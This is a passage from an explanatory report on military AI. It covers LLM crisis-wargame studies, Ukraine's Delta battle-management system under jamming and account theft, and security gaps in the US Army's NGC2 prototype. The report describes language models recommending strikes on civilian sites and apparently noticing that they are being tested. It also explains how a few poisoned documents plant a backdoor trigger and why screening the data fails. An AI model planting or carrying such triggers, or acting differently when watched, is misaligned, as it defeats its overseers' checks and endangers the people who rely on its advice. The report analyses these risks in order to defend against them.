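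The average forecast errors also don't show the mistakes that mattered most. In a 12-turn game, Claude was close to winning at turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier threat as a sign of weakness. Claude expected a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won. A forecaster that assumes the opponent will keep acting as before can do well on most turns but fail on the turn that decides the game.

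### Different answers to the same question

A list of fixed actions makes scoring easy but hides how much a model's advice varies. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, used a version of the same Taiwan crisis and let five models answer in their own words. They asked a model the same question 20 times and compared all 190 pairs of answers, using software that estimates how similar two texts are in meaning. The score was 0 for identical texts and near 1 for unrelated ones. To calibrate the scale, they compared ordinary texts with altered versions. Substituting synonyms gave 0.08, reordering gave 0.17 and changing the meaning gave 0.37.

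All five models gave answers that differed in more than wording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini varied least, and GPT-4 varied most. Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's output, and at zero the same text should produce nearly the same answer every time. But Shrivastava and colleagues found that even at zero, for most of the models, rewording the question without changing its meaning could cause larger differences than randomness had. Lowering the temperature would therefore not ensure consistent advice in a real headquarters, where reports never arrive in exactly the same words.

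Language models can give different answers to the same question, even an easy one. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft Copilot which military documents it could usefully summarise, and it gave a different list on another day.

A model's answers may vary and still all be sound, and a staff that wants several courses of action may welcome the variation. It becomes a problem when the commander sees only one answer. If Tuesday's advice differs from Monday's, the enemy may have moved, or a different officer may have written the summary. A staff could check how much the wording matters by asking the same question 20 times in different words. If 11 answers recommend waiting and nine recommend a strike, the advice is close to random.

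### Strikes on civilian targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the design of Rivera and colleagues to study which targets models choose. Six fictional nations fought a 14-turn air conflict set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Each nation could take three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included five strikes on military targets, five on "dual-use" sites such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian sites such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

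The categories follow the law of war, which forbids attacks on civilian objects. A power station can be a lawful target if it contributes to the enemy's military action and destroying it brings a definite advantage, but the attacker must weigh that advantage against the expected harm to civilians. Only people can break these rules, so the benchmark measures how often a model proposes an action that could put whoever approves it in breach. The results come from 30 simulations per model.

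| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.5 | About two-thirds | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | About one-third | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.9 | About one-sixth | 14.8 |

The gap between Llama and Gemini is statistically significant, but the one between GPT-4o and Gemini could be due to chance. The region did not significantly affect the number of civilian strikes. All three models avoided civilian sites most of the time. Picking at random from the list would have produced about 42 civilian strikes in a simulation of 252 actions.

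Drinkall also assigned each dual-use and civilian target an expected number of civilian deaths, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city, based on past attacks. The average per strike was 28.4 for Llama and 17.6 for Gemini. Across all three models, the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These estimates are rough because they ignore warnings and the time of day, but the rise suggests that a single-question test would miss some of the risk. Other researchers give models openly unlawful orders and count how many they refuse, but a model could pass that test and still choose a hospital from a list of targets ten turns into a simulated war.

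A simple filter could block every civilian strike in this experiment, because the list labels the hospital as a hospital. The dual-use strikes are harder to handle because each needs a legal judgement based on facts the simulation leaves out. The benchmark also does not cover errors like the one at Minab, where the target record was wrong, so even a model that never chose targets labelled as schools would have recommended striking the school.

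### How an opponent could use the advice

A model's tendencies matter more when an opponent knows them. Suppose an opponent is considering a patrol across a ceasefire line. The patrol gains 3 points if nobody responds and loses 5 if it meets force. If the opponent thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected result is −1, so the opponent does not send the patrol. Now suppose the opponent has tested a commercial copy of the model that advises the commander on the other side, and found that it recommends restraint nine times in ten. If the commander follows the advice, the patrol gains 2.2 points on average.

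Similarly, in Payne's open-ended games, opponents came to expect restraint from GPT-5.2, and it lost every game against another model. In the deadline games, however, opponents who still expected restraint lost most of the time. Relying on a model's past behavior is therefore risky for its opponents too, since their knowledge of it can go out of date, as a headquarters' knowledge of the enemy can.

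An opponent may also want to provoke aggressive advice, for example so that the commander fires first and loses the support of allies. Any government can create a deadline by issuing an ultimatum, and an opponent could also plant a false warning. When one scenario reported that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack, Claude began one game by pulling its forces back, on the grounds that the intelligence was uncertain. In another game, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. An opponent who knew which model a headquarters used would have some idea whether a planted report was likely to work.

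The evidence on inconsistency suggests a limit to this. If small changes in wording alter the advice, an opponent who doesn't know the headquarters' exact instructions and reports can't predict every answer. But the opponent may need to know only a general tendency, such as caution when there is no deadline. Accidental variation also protects a commander less well than the lottery in the convoy example, because nobody chooses its odds to guard against the worst case.

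### How far the results apply to real advisers

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that users can control escalation, so alarm about it is premature. They repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. The average escalation score was 6.37 at the standard temperature and 3.33 at a temperature near zero. An instruction of fewer than 50 words, which told the model to think about de-escalation first, cut the score to 2.76 and eliminated nuclear attacks.

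This is good evidence that prompts matter, at least for one small model, but it is less reassuring than Elbaum and Panter suggest. If 50 words can halve the score, 50 other words could presumably raise it. A careless officer might write them, or an enemy might get them into the reports the model reads. The experiment also did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims. GPT-5.2's losses show that an adviser can be restrained and still give advice that an opponent exploits.

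The scripts are another weakness, because half the actions on Drinkall's list were strikes and Payne's rules rewarded escalation. Neither study can therefore show how often a model would recommend strikes or escalation in a real crisis. The differences between models are more convincing, because a shared script can't explain them. In Payne's scenario about keeping the trust of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings.

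The models may also have recognised that they were playing a game. In one of Payne's games, Claude justified an attack by noting what "the scenario explicitly states", as a player would cite the rules. In a related test, Lamparth and colleagues stressed to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the people they simulated were only role-playing, and the results did not change significantly. Newer models are probably better at noticing a test, but the effect on their play is hard to predict. They might play more boldly because nobody can die, or more carefully because someone is checking.

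Few studies compare models with human players. Payne had none, so his results can't show that models use nuclear weapons more readily than people would under the same rules. He contrasts his results with the record of real crises since 1945, but leaders in those crises feared that real cities would be destroyed. The human teams recruited by Lamparth and colleagues are a better comparison, though they leaned towards a US point of view, and an expert's choice in a game isn't necessarily the right one. Having officers play Payne's game would be an inexpensive way to fill much of this gap.

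None of the experiments tested a system that a military uses. A fielded adviser has its own instructions and access to military documents, and an officer can reject what it proposes, although people often accept such advice too readily. Newer models have already overtaken those in Payne's games. The finding most likely to hold for fielded systems and newer models is that models differ from one another, since it appeared under several sets of rules and in several generations of models. A headquarters that changes suppliers should therefore expect the advice it receives on escalation to change too. It could measure the change by running the same set of crisis briefs, each with and without a deadline, on every new model before staff use it.

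## How Ukraine's Delta system fares under jamming, deception and intrusion

Ukrainian commanders use Delta, the country's battlefield management system, to see the battlefield, pick targets and coordinate drones. Unlike the advisers in those crisis experiments, which no army had fielded, Delta has been used for years against an enemy that jams its links, hides from its sensors and tries to steal its users' passwords. Ukraine publishes a lot about what the system achieves and much less about how often it is wrong.

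### From a volunteers' map to the whole army

In 2014, volunteers fighting Russian-backed separatists in eastern Ukraine began using small drones to find targets for artillery. They passed the coordinates through a chain of radio calls, and by the time the guns were ready, the target had often left. Their group, Aerorozvidka, built Delta, a shared digital map, to get coordinates to the guns faster. As Méheut and Konovalova report in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (2026), NATO helped pay for it, but for years most of the army kept using paper maps. That changed in 2022, when a co-founder of the group in nearly encircled Kyiv used Delta to find weak points in the advancing Russian columns, partly from tips from civilians who had seen tanks drive past.

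The defence ministry took over Delta in 2023. In 2025 the minister ordered its use at every level of the armed forces and said it would become "the only source for all data exchange", according to Janes.

CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* describes how Delta's map works. Centres in eight cities combine reports from drones, satellites, fixed cameras, sensors and scouts. Soldiers open the map on a phone or tablet, and their level of command determines what they can see. Each entry for an enemy object includes a classification, a picture and a source, so a user who doubts the entry can contact whoever reported it. Delta keeps old entries, which lets an officer check when a unit first saw a howitzer and who has already attacked it.

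Other modules build on the map. Vezha streams drone video to command posts, where operators mark what they see. Mission Control schedules drone flights so that units don't jam each other or compete for radio frequencies. The newest module, Order Desk, tracks supplies on their way to the front. UA.News' *W systemie bojowym DELTA uruchomiono funkcję śledzenia dostaw sprzętu na pozycje* reports that the pilot version handled more than 10,000 deliveries in six weeks, totalling almost 500 tonnes. The average delivery was about 50 kilograms, so these were mostly small loads for forward positions. Ukraine, like the United States, seems to have digitised data on the enemy well before data on its own supplies.

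### What the AI does, and on what scale

Most of Delta's AI detects objects in video. A platform called Avengers searches drone and camera feeds for vehicles and draws coloured frames around them. At a command post Méheut and Konovalova visited, a frame turned red around a Russian soldier running along a tree line. An officer logged the position, a marker appeared on the map for every unit nearby, and three attack drones took off within minutes. The chief of staff of a battalion elsewhere said the time from reporting an enemy position to the first artillery round had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five.

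AI plays a smaller part in sorting written reports. CSIS described plans for software that turns text into map objects, and in August 2026 the ministry's AI centre showed a chatbot, SPECTR, that uses Delta's data to answer questions. Commanders had not yet tried it for planning attacks.

In October 2025 the government said that automatic detection took 2.2 seconds on average. UNITED24 Media reports that it found 70 per cent of individual pieces of enemy equipment, but Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* calls the same figure "accuracy", which is a different measure. Neither report gives the number of false alarms. Night detection was still in development, which gave Russian drivers a reason to move after dark.

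The published totals have grown quickly.

| Period | Reported figure | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | More than 2,000 targets a day | More than 2,000 |
| August to October 2025 | More than 130,000 targets destroyed or damaged | About 2,100 |
| January 2026 | 105,798 confirmed hits | About 3,400 |
| June 2026 | 200,218 confirmed hits | About 6,700 |

The 2026 figures come from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. They include hits on soldiers, shelters and small drones as well as vehicles. Because the programme that produces them rewards units for the strikes they record, some of the growth may reflect better record-keeping. The ministry also cites 820,000 reports on the results of engagements over the past year. A steady rise from the January total to the June total would give about 900,000 hits in six months,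 so the two counts must use different definitions. The figures are good evidence that the army uses Delta constantly, but they do not measure how many map markers are correct.

### Jamming and lost connections

Russia has tried to copy Delta, according to RUSI's *Russia's Cyber Campaign Shifts to Ukraine's Frontlines*. It has also attacked the connection that front-line users depend on. Delta keeps its data on servers abroad, and units near the front mostly reach them through Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX. Many strike drones also use Starlink.

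Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia using electronic warfare against Starlink satellite communications* dates the first recorded jamming of Starlink to 2023, near Kharkiv. Ukrainian forces found and destroyed that jammer, and saw no large-scale jamming until 2026, when their drones had begun to hit Russian supply lines well behind the front. The new jammer, Volna Kupol Garant, fills six trailers and beams interference up at the satellites. It can disrupt Starlink within a radius of 2.5 kilometres, an area of about 20 square kilometres. Ukraine had located ten of these jammers and destroyed two by July, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia has found way to jam Starlink and take down Ukraine's drones* (2026). Ten could cover 200 square kilometres, a tiny part of a front more than a thousand kilometres long but enough to shield some depots and headquarters.

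Inside such a circle, drones lose their link, the video stops and the map goes out of date, though the staff can at least see that this has happened. The jammer needs so much power that its position can be detected, and a drone crew commander said that flights returned to normal as soon as his regiment had hit one. Mukhina (2026), in *The days are long gone when EW complex looked like six trailers*, reports that Russia had adapted again by November, with more jammers, now camouflaged, each covering perhaps 25 square kilometres.

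Jamming satellite navigation could do subtler damage. If a drone has the wrong position, its operator may mark a real tank in the wrong field, and the map will still look normal. The operator can check the position against roads and buildings in the video before placing the marker. Crews also record the interference they meet, and the map shows known jamming stations, so planners can route later flights around them. How often wrong coordinates have reached the map is not public.

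Two of the widest interruptions were failures of Starlink itself. On 24 July 2025 a software fault cut the service along the entire front for about two and a half hours. Ukraine's drone commander said that crews flew missions without video and used strike drones for reconnaissance, according to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (2025). Another unit postponed several operations. The service failed again in September, as Euromaidan Press reported in *Frontline without internet* (2025).

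Ukrainians disagree about how serious this dependence is. Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded a system that gathers drone feeds, told Reuters that without the internet "the ability to conduct combat operations is practically gone". Lyuba Shipovich, who runs a Ukrainian technology charity, told CEPA, a Washington policy institute, that Delta's ability to work offline gives it a huge advantage over Palantir's software. Both can be right, because a phone that loses its connection can keep the map it has already downloaded but can't receive new sightings. That map is still useful for locating trenches and minefields, but much less useful for anything that moves.

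Russian forces, which had been using smuggled Starlink terminals, fared worse. In February 2026 SpaceX began to switch off every terminal in Ukraine not registered through Delta or Diia, a government app, according to Kolomychenko (2026). Naber's *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline* (2026) quotes a soldier complaining in an intercepted communication that his side has only "radios, cables and pigeons" left. The Institute for the Study of War judged that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines. This is only partly encouraging for Ukraine, because SpaceX could cut off its forces too. Reuters has reported that the company's owner, Elon Musk, ordered a cut in coverage during a Ukrainian offensive in 2022.

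### Decoys and disguised cargo

Russian units have also learned to disguise their fuel deliveries. According to IBTimes UK's *Russia's New Weapon Against Ukraine?*, they move fuel in water tankers and in lorries painted to look like milk lorries. Their convoys have become smaller and use less visible roads. A commander who counts military vehicles on the map will therefore underestimate how much fuel is reaching the front. If Ukrainian crews respond by treating every milk lorry as suspect, they will eventually hit a civilian one.

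CSIS writes that Avengers can detect camouflaged vehicles and distinguish decoys from real ones. This is plausible for crude decoys, but CSIS gives no error rates, and the claim goes out of date whenever the enemy builds a better decoy. A decoy that fools both the software and the crew may also enter the records as a successful strike. The reward programme might make this worse, since a crew that earns credit for hitting a howitzer has little reason to check closely whether it was a wooden decoy.

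The best protection against deception is to compare different kinds of evidence. A wooden howitzer may look real on video, but it does not fire or produce radio traffic. One unit told Méheut and Konovalova that Delta had revealed a hidden artillery crew by combining scattered sightings that meant little on their own. The comparison helps only if the sources are independent, so three reports based on the same drone video do not corroborate each other.

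Ukraine can also retrain its models on new disguises, and few armies have as much footage for this. Delta carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, and developers have trained detection software on millions of hours of footage. Retraining on new footage corrects for distribution shift as the war goes on, but somebody has to see through a disguise before anyone can label it correctly. KataGo's developers had the same difficulty with the ring trick. A milk lorry carrying diesel will be labelled "milk lorry" in the training data until a crew stops it and finds the fuel. Ukraine has not said how long it usually takes to get an updated model to the front line after such a discovery.

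### Stolen accounts

In August 2022, hackers copied Delta's login page and used the fake to capture one user's details. That December, they used a hacked defence ministry email address to send Delta users false warnings about expired security certificates, with attached software that stole documents and browsing data. The ministry told The Record that it had stopped the second attack while it was still in preparation (*Military operations software in Ukraine was hit by Russian hackers*).

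Between these two attacks, a pro-Russian group called Joker DPR announced that it had broken into Delta and could watch the Ukrainian army in real time. Recorded Future's *Joker DPR and the Information War* (2023) considers this unlikely. The images the group published could have come from ordinary user accounts, and Ukraine officially adopted the system three months later. The firm also argues that Russian state media would have kept quiet about a real breach so that Russia could exploit it. This argument is weaker, because propagandists do not always know what the intelligence services would prefer. Even if the boast was mostly false, it may have done harm. Officers who believe the enemy can read the map will hesitate to put their own positions on it, which makes it less accurate for everyone.

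A stolen account lets an enemy see what its owner can see. RUSI says Russian agencies trick soldiers out of their passwords to view Ukraine's shared picture of the battlefield. They also collect phones from the dead and captured. One Ukrainian expert warned that the Russians could use such a phone to read a unit's group messages for another month. RUSI traces a deadly strike on a Ukrainian brigade in November 2023 to one soldier's account on Signal, the messaging app, so an enemy can do such damage without breaking into Delta itself.

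Attackers keep changing their methods. Black's *Signals of Trouble* (2025) describes fake pages for Kropyva, a Ukrainian artillery app, with a code that secretly linked the soldier's Signal account to a Russian device. In July 2026, hackers using an account named "Delta_security" threatened users with suspension to make them install a fake antivirus program, according to ThaiCERT's *UAC-0145 Hackers Use ClickFix Technique and Fake Applications to Target Users* (2026). The program took contacts, documents and the owner's real-time location from the phone (The Hacker News, 2026). The location alone could be enough for an artillery strike.

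Ukraine has responded mainly by limiting what one theft can expose. Tiered access keeps a private's login from opening a general's map. Delta's security staff look for unusual behaviour by accounts, and developers who handle personal data take regular polygraph tests. Another tool creates an encrypted area on a soldier's own phone, which administrators can wipe remotely, but CSIS found that its use was voluntary. Censor.NET's *DELTA combat system successfully passes independent cybersecurity assessment* reports the ministry's statement that an international company had checked more than 160 security requirements and found no deviations. That is reassuring about the servers, but it is little evidence of whether a tired soldier would be fooled by a convincing message on his phone.

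All these cases involve spying. An intruder who could add markers as well as read them would be more dangerous, because a false report of tanks in the north could pull drones away from the south. Each object has a picture and a named source attached, which makes this harder, but an intruder using a real soldier's account could file the report under that soldier's name.

### Strikes on networks and servers

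Physical attack has probably disrupted the map less than one might expect. Russia can't easily bomb servers in other countries, and satellite links keep units online after strikes have destroyed the local mobile network. Command posts have moved underground. But with the servers abroad, every unit needs a working link to them as well as electricity for its terminal. Russian attacks on the power grid caused widespread blackouts again in the autumn of 2026.

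### NATO exercises and Hedgehog 2025

Several NATO exercises have tested whether Delta can exchange data with allied systems. At one of them, Ukraine tried one data standard in one area in 2019, and five standards in 13 areas in July 2024. That September, the Ukrainian navy used Delta in Portugal to coordinate more than 50 uncrewed vessels, vehicles and aircraft. The 2026 edition of the Portuguese exercise again confirmed Delta's compatibility, according to LB.ua's *Німеччина першою отримає доступ до української системи DELTA* (2026). These results are useful for an alliance, but exchanging data correctly with allied systems is a different problem from keeping it correct while an enemy interferes.

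The 2025 Hedgehog exercise in Estonia was closer to combat. CEPA reports that more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries took part, and that ten Ukrainian drone specialists attached to Estonian units used Delta. The drone side "eliminated" two battalions in a day and left their parent formations unable to fight. A former Estonian drone specialist who was there told the Wall Street Journal that the results were "horrible" for the opposing British and Estonian troops. A Ukrainian officer said "It was like a carnival for us", recalling that vehicles kept appearing on the screen without a break.

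The kills were simulated, and the figure of two battalions comes from one participant, as reported by a newspaper. Real drones miss, as the first one did against the soldier at the tree line, and real units scatter after the first losses. The reports also don't say whether anybody jammed the drones, put out decoys or tried to compromise Delta accounts. Since no similar team flew without Delta, nobody can separate the software's contribution from that of the crews' wartime experience, which was probably considerable. Hedgehog is strong evidence that NATO troops who drive around in the open are easy targets for a well-connected drone force, but it hardly tests Delta under attack. A rematch in which the losing side had six months to study how Delta's users find targets would be much more informative.

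Germany may soon provide more evidence. In November 2026 it became the first country to sign up for access to Delta, but the deal excludes Ukrainian combat data, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Germany first country to receive access to Ukraine's Delta combat system*. German testers will therefore get the software without the many fresh reports that make it useful at the front.

### Working with late, partial or false data

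Graceful degradation means a system gets worse gradually as it loses data or connections, instead of failing all at once. The tasks a headquarters can still perform depend on what has gone wrong with its data.

Late data are still good for targets that stay put, such as bridges, but quickly lose value for moving ones. A vehicle driving at 30 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction could be anywhere in an area of about 20 square kilometres after five minutes, and of more than 300 after 20 minutes. If the map shows the age of every marker, a staff that has lost its live feeds can therefore stop chasing vehicles and keep shelling known positions and guarding crossings.

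When data is partial, a commander may mistake an empty stretch of map for a safe one. It may be empty because the enemy is absent or because no drone has flown there recently. Delta could use its flight records to distinguish the two, for example by shading any area that no sensor has covered in the past hour. The commander could then send a scout to a shaded area or keep a reserve nearby.

False data are the hardest to handle because nothing seems to be missing. If the staff discover that someone has stolen an account, they need to find every marker that came from it and every decision that relied on those markers. Delta keeps old entries and their sources, which should help. Until the check is complete, the staff can rely on evidence the intruder could not have altered, such as a call to a unit that can see the place.

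Decentralised command makes all of this easier. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, describe the US Army's version, mission command, in which subordinates carry out the commander's intent in their own way. A battalion that knows it must keep the enemy off a crossing until dawn can carry on through a two-hour outage that would stop a battalion relying on headquarters to assign each target. The approach needs competent junior leaders and a good deal of trust, and software like Delta can erode both. Matei and Reed warn that a general who can see every platoon on a screen will be tempted to direct it.

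A headquarters also needs a backup. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, recommends secondary systems that staffs have rehearsed with. Ukraine's order to run all data exchange through Delta works against this recommendation. Kropyva may be more valuable as a backup because it shares some data with Delta without being fully part of it. A simple drill would be to switch off Delta without warning for two and a half hours, the length of the 2025 outage, and count how many of the unit's tasks still get done.

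### How far the lessons reach at sea and in the air

Delta's record comes mainly from a land war along a slow-moving front, under more drones than any previous army has faced. Crews watch the same fields every day and can see from thousands of recorded strikes a day where the map was wrong. In a naval campaign, there would be far fewer targets and far fewer chances to observe them. An hour after the last sighting, a ship travelling at 20 knots could be anywhere in about 4,300 square kilometres of open sea, and there may be no cheap drone near enough to check. A fleet fooled once by a decoy could use up missiles it can't replace for months, whereas a Ukrainian crew that hits a wooden gun loses one drone and learns from the mistake.

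Air campaigns are also harder to decentralise than ground operations, because strike aircraft depend on shared tankers and escorts, while an infantry company that is cut off can still hold its trench. CSIS cites two Ukrainian long-range strikes in 2024, on a refinery about 900 miles away and an air base about 1,200 miles away, as signs of how large an operation Ukraine's software can support. CSIS does not show what Delta contributed to either strike, and a few raids on fixed sites require much less coordination than hundreds of sorties a day.

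The findings about accounts and connections should carry over best to other military settings. A fleet or an air operations centre also relies on satellite links, distant servers and people who open messages, and an enemy can send those people the same false security warning.

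## Testing an army command network and battlefield AI against attack

The US Army is building a networked command system called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). In September 2025 an army official warned that an enemy could get into the prototype and stay there unnoticed. Under its SABER programme, DARPA has begun assembling a red team to attack AI-enabled vehicles and drones in field exercises. Of the two efforts, only NGC2 has produced public findings about weaknesses so far.

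### The September 2025 memo

NGC2 replaces separate army systems for artillery, supply and airspace. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit by the office that checks federal spending for the US Congress, describes four layers in the system. Radios and satellite links form the transport layer, and computers and cloud storage form the infrastructure layer. The data layer supplies the application layer, which includes the maps and planning tools that soldiers use. In July 2025 Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies.

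In a memo signed on 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the army's information office, wrote that the army should treat the prototype as "very high risk", according to the Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or job. The system kept no log of what users did. It also ran outside companies' applications that the army had not assessed. One of them had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed examining.

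The lack of access limits and logs in the NGC2 prototype made each other worse. One stolen password would have opened everything, and nobody could have found out afterwards what the thief had read or changed. Russian hackers have stolen Delta users' passwords in Ukraine, but Delta's tiers limit what one account can open. The counts of flaws are harder to interpret. Scanning software often flags weaknesses that an attacker can't reach, so 200 unexamined findings might include dozens that an attacker could use, or none.

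Collins (2025) adds in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* that Chiulli saw a rush to add features without proper oversight. That same month, soldiers at Fort Carson in Colorado were already using the prototype to fire live howitzer missions.

### The replies

Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the problems. Palantir said no vulnerabilities had been found in its platform. That is consistent with the memo, because the flaws Chiulli counted were in other companies' applications. The army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, described the memo as part of a process that had helped sort and reduce the risks.

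Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, gave the most specific answer, in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). He said the company had simply turned on security features that its software already had but the first prototype did not use. This is plausible for access limits and logging, but it does not cover the outside applications, because no setting in Anduril's software can repair another company's code. Logs also record only what happens after logging is turned on, so they could not show whether anybody had misused the prototype earlier.

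Access control was also unfinished. At an army conference that autumn, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the army's networks, described "attribute-based" control as something the army still wanted to achieve, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. Under this method, every piece of data carries labels, which the system compares with facts about the user, such as clearance, unit and task. An ammunition clerk could then see how many shells a battery has left but not the intelligence on its target. The army must first label all the data correctly, which is a lot of work because much of the data is in local spreadsheets.

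The army's under secretary, Mike Obadal, thought Chiulli should have raised the concerns in a conversation with the right people instead of writing the memo. A conversation may well get a fault fixed sooner, but it leaves no record for the next tester to check. Before the Minab strike, an analyst's written remark about the school never reached a commander, and a spoken one would probably have had even less chance of doing so.

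### How one false record spreads

A breach of the data layer is more dangerous than a breach of one application because every tool above it uses the same records. Suppose an intruder changes the recorded capacity of a bridge from 40 tonnes to 80. The route planner sends 60-tonne tanks across, and the supply tool schedules fuel for the far bank. The software that checks whether a course of action is feasible approves the plan, and a language model writes a confident brief about the crossing. All four programs have worked correctly from the same wrong number, so an officer who compares their outputs will find that they agree.

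The damage depends on what the intruder can do. An intruder who can only read the data may learn where every unit is but cannot corrupt anything. One who controls a single application can mislead its users, and can also mislead everyone else if that application can write to the shared store. The unassessed applications in the memo were therefore a risk even to soldiers who never opened them.

If developers retrain a model on stored data that contains false entries, the errors stay in the model even after someone corrects the database.

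Logs make the clean-up much easier. If a stolen account has altered 30 records out of 100,000, the staff can use the log to find and restore those 30. Without a log, they would have to distrust the whole store, and checking it at a minute per record would take about 1,700 hours. They could shorten this by starting with the records that matter most to the current plan, such as those on the bridge, and asking an engineer at the site.

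The two divisions testing NGC2 had been using competing versions of its data layer. In June 2026 the army chose a single data layer for both. *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (U.S. Army, 2026) names Anduril as the lead, with Palantir and a smaller company, Raft. Security teams now have one data layer to protect instead of two, but a flaw in it would affect every unit that receives the system.

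### Scanning and field tests in 2026

By the summer of 2026, NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports that each now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it, and that security teams keep scanning it afterwards. Army Cyber Command has run assessments alongside the field tests and passed its findings to the developers. These steps directly address the memo's complaint about unassessed software.

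In one recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour by an application and automatically quarantined it while investigators looked into it. This is the best public evidence that the new monitoring is useful, but the army has not said whether the application was actually compromised. A false alarm during a battle could take away a tool that a unit needs. To judge the monitoring, testers would have to plant harmless imitations of intrusions and count how many it misses and how often it shuts down healthy programs.

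Scanning code does not show whether the data passing through it is true, or whether the person using a password is its owner. Security also has to be usable in combat. An early version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors change it so that soldiers log in once, with further checks in the background. That was sensible, because people who can't get into a system will find ways around its security. But the single login makes a tablet captured while logged in more valuable to the enemy, so the background checks have to detect a change of user.

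The army has also tested the network under attack. In May 2026 the 4th Infantry Division held an exercise that included cyber and electronic attacks based on real threats. In July about 10,000 of its soldiers trained for ten days against an opposing force in the Mojave Desert. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that hardware overheated, connections failed fairly often and some applications did not show all the data soldiers needed. Soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Some kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use the tablets, which gave them a backup that could not be hacked.

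At the end of the exercise the army announced that NGC2 was ready for more units, although the division's commander called it "functional but not optimized" in DVIDS's *Army leaders*. The army has not published how many of the simulated attacks succeeded or how long intruders went unnoticed. GAO found that the army, in its evaluation of a test in January and February 2026, judged the communication links resilient but not stressed to their full capacity. The army left for later events a review of the system's vulnerabilities and a profile of how well it would survive new threats. Those events may have taken place by July, but no results are public.

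The evidence shows that the army has improved its procedures for finding flaws, but not yet how well the network holds up against a capable attacker. Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding* describes a provision in Congress's final defence policy bill for fiscal 2026 that would withhold half the system's funding until the army explains its plans for buying, testing and fielding it. The army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032.

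### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

An enemy can also attack a model before anyone installs it, by poisoning its training data. This can create a backdoor, a flaw that lets the model behave normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular word or a painted mark. A model that makes no errors in 3,000 random test cases probably has an error rate below 0.1 per cent on similar cases, but a trigger absent from those tests could still work every time.

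An attacker may not need many examples to corrupt a model. Executive Gov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to give a language model a backdoor. This matters to the military because the Pentagon offers its staff commercial language models, which are trained partly on public web pages. But the backdoor in that study only made the models produce gibberish, which any user would notice. Implanting a subtle bias in military advice could be much harder.

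Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* one way that screening the training data, the obvious defence, can fail. They told a small language model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. Another copy, trained on the same lists together with 100,000 ordinary ones, answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else or no name.

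A person reading the 5,000 lists would have seen nothing wrong. A more careful screener who trained a trial model on them and tested it would also have passed them as harmless. The clean data made the difference. Clarke and colleagues hypothesise that the model mostly links the behaviour to the task when the name and the task always appear together, and that the ordinary lists show it that the task does not call for German, which leaves the name as the explanation.

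The researchers found the same pattern with other behaviour. In one experiment, a model given a particular instruction produced harmful or hostile answers 6.7 per cent of the time after training on the suspect data alone, and 15.7 per cent after training on a mixture. Under a normal instruction, the rate hardly changed. In another, a simple image classifier made a planted mistake on 9.8 per cent of marked test images at first, and on 60.5 per cent after the researchers added correctly labelled pictures. That experiment is the closest to the recognition models in a system like Maven, although it used pictures of handwritten digits.

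The researchers used small models and data built for the purpose. Nobody has shown the effect in a large commercial model, or in the first and longest stage of training. The experiments still show that testing one batch of data alone can give the wrong answer. A supplier who certifies a dataset cannot promise that it will stay harmless after a customer mixes it with other data. Developers should test the finished model too, and again whenever they retrain it. They also need to know which batch each example came from, so that they can remove a bad batch and retrain. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify the source of the data before mixing it, but have not tried this.

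The problem is worse for armed forces that retrain models on footage from the front, as Ukraine does, because the enemy supplies part of that training data by choosing what to drive past the cameras.

### Chinese writing on attacking command systems

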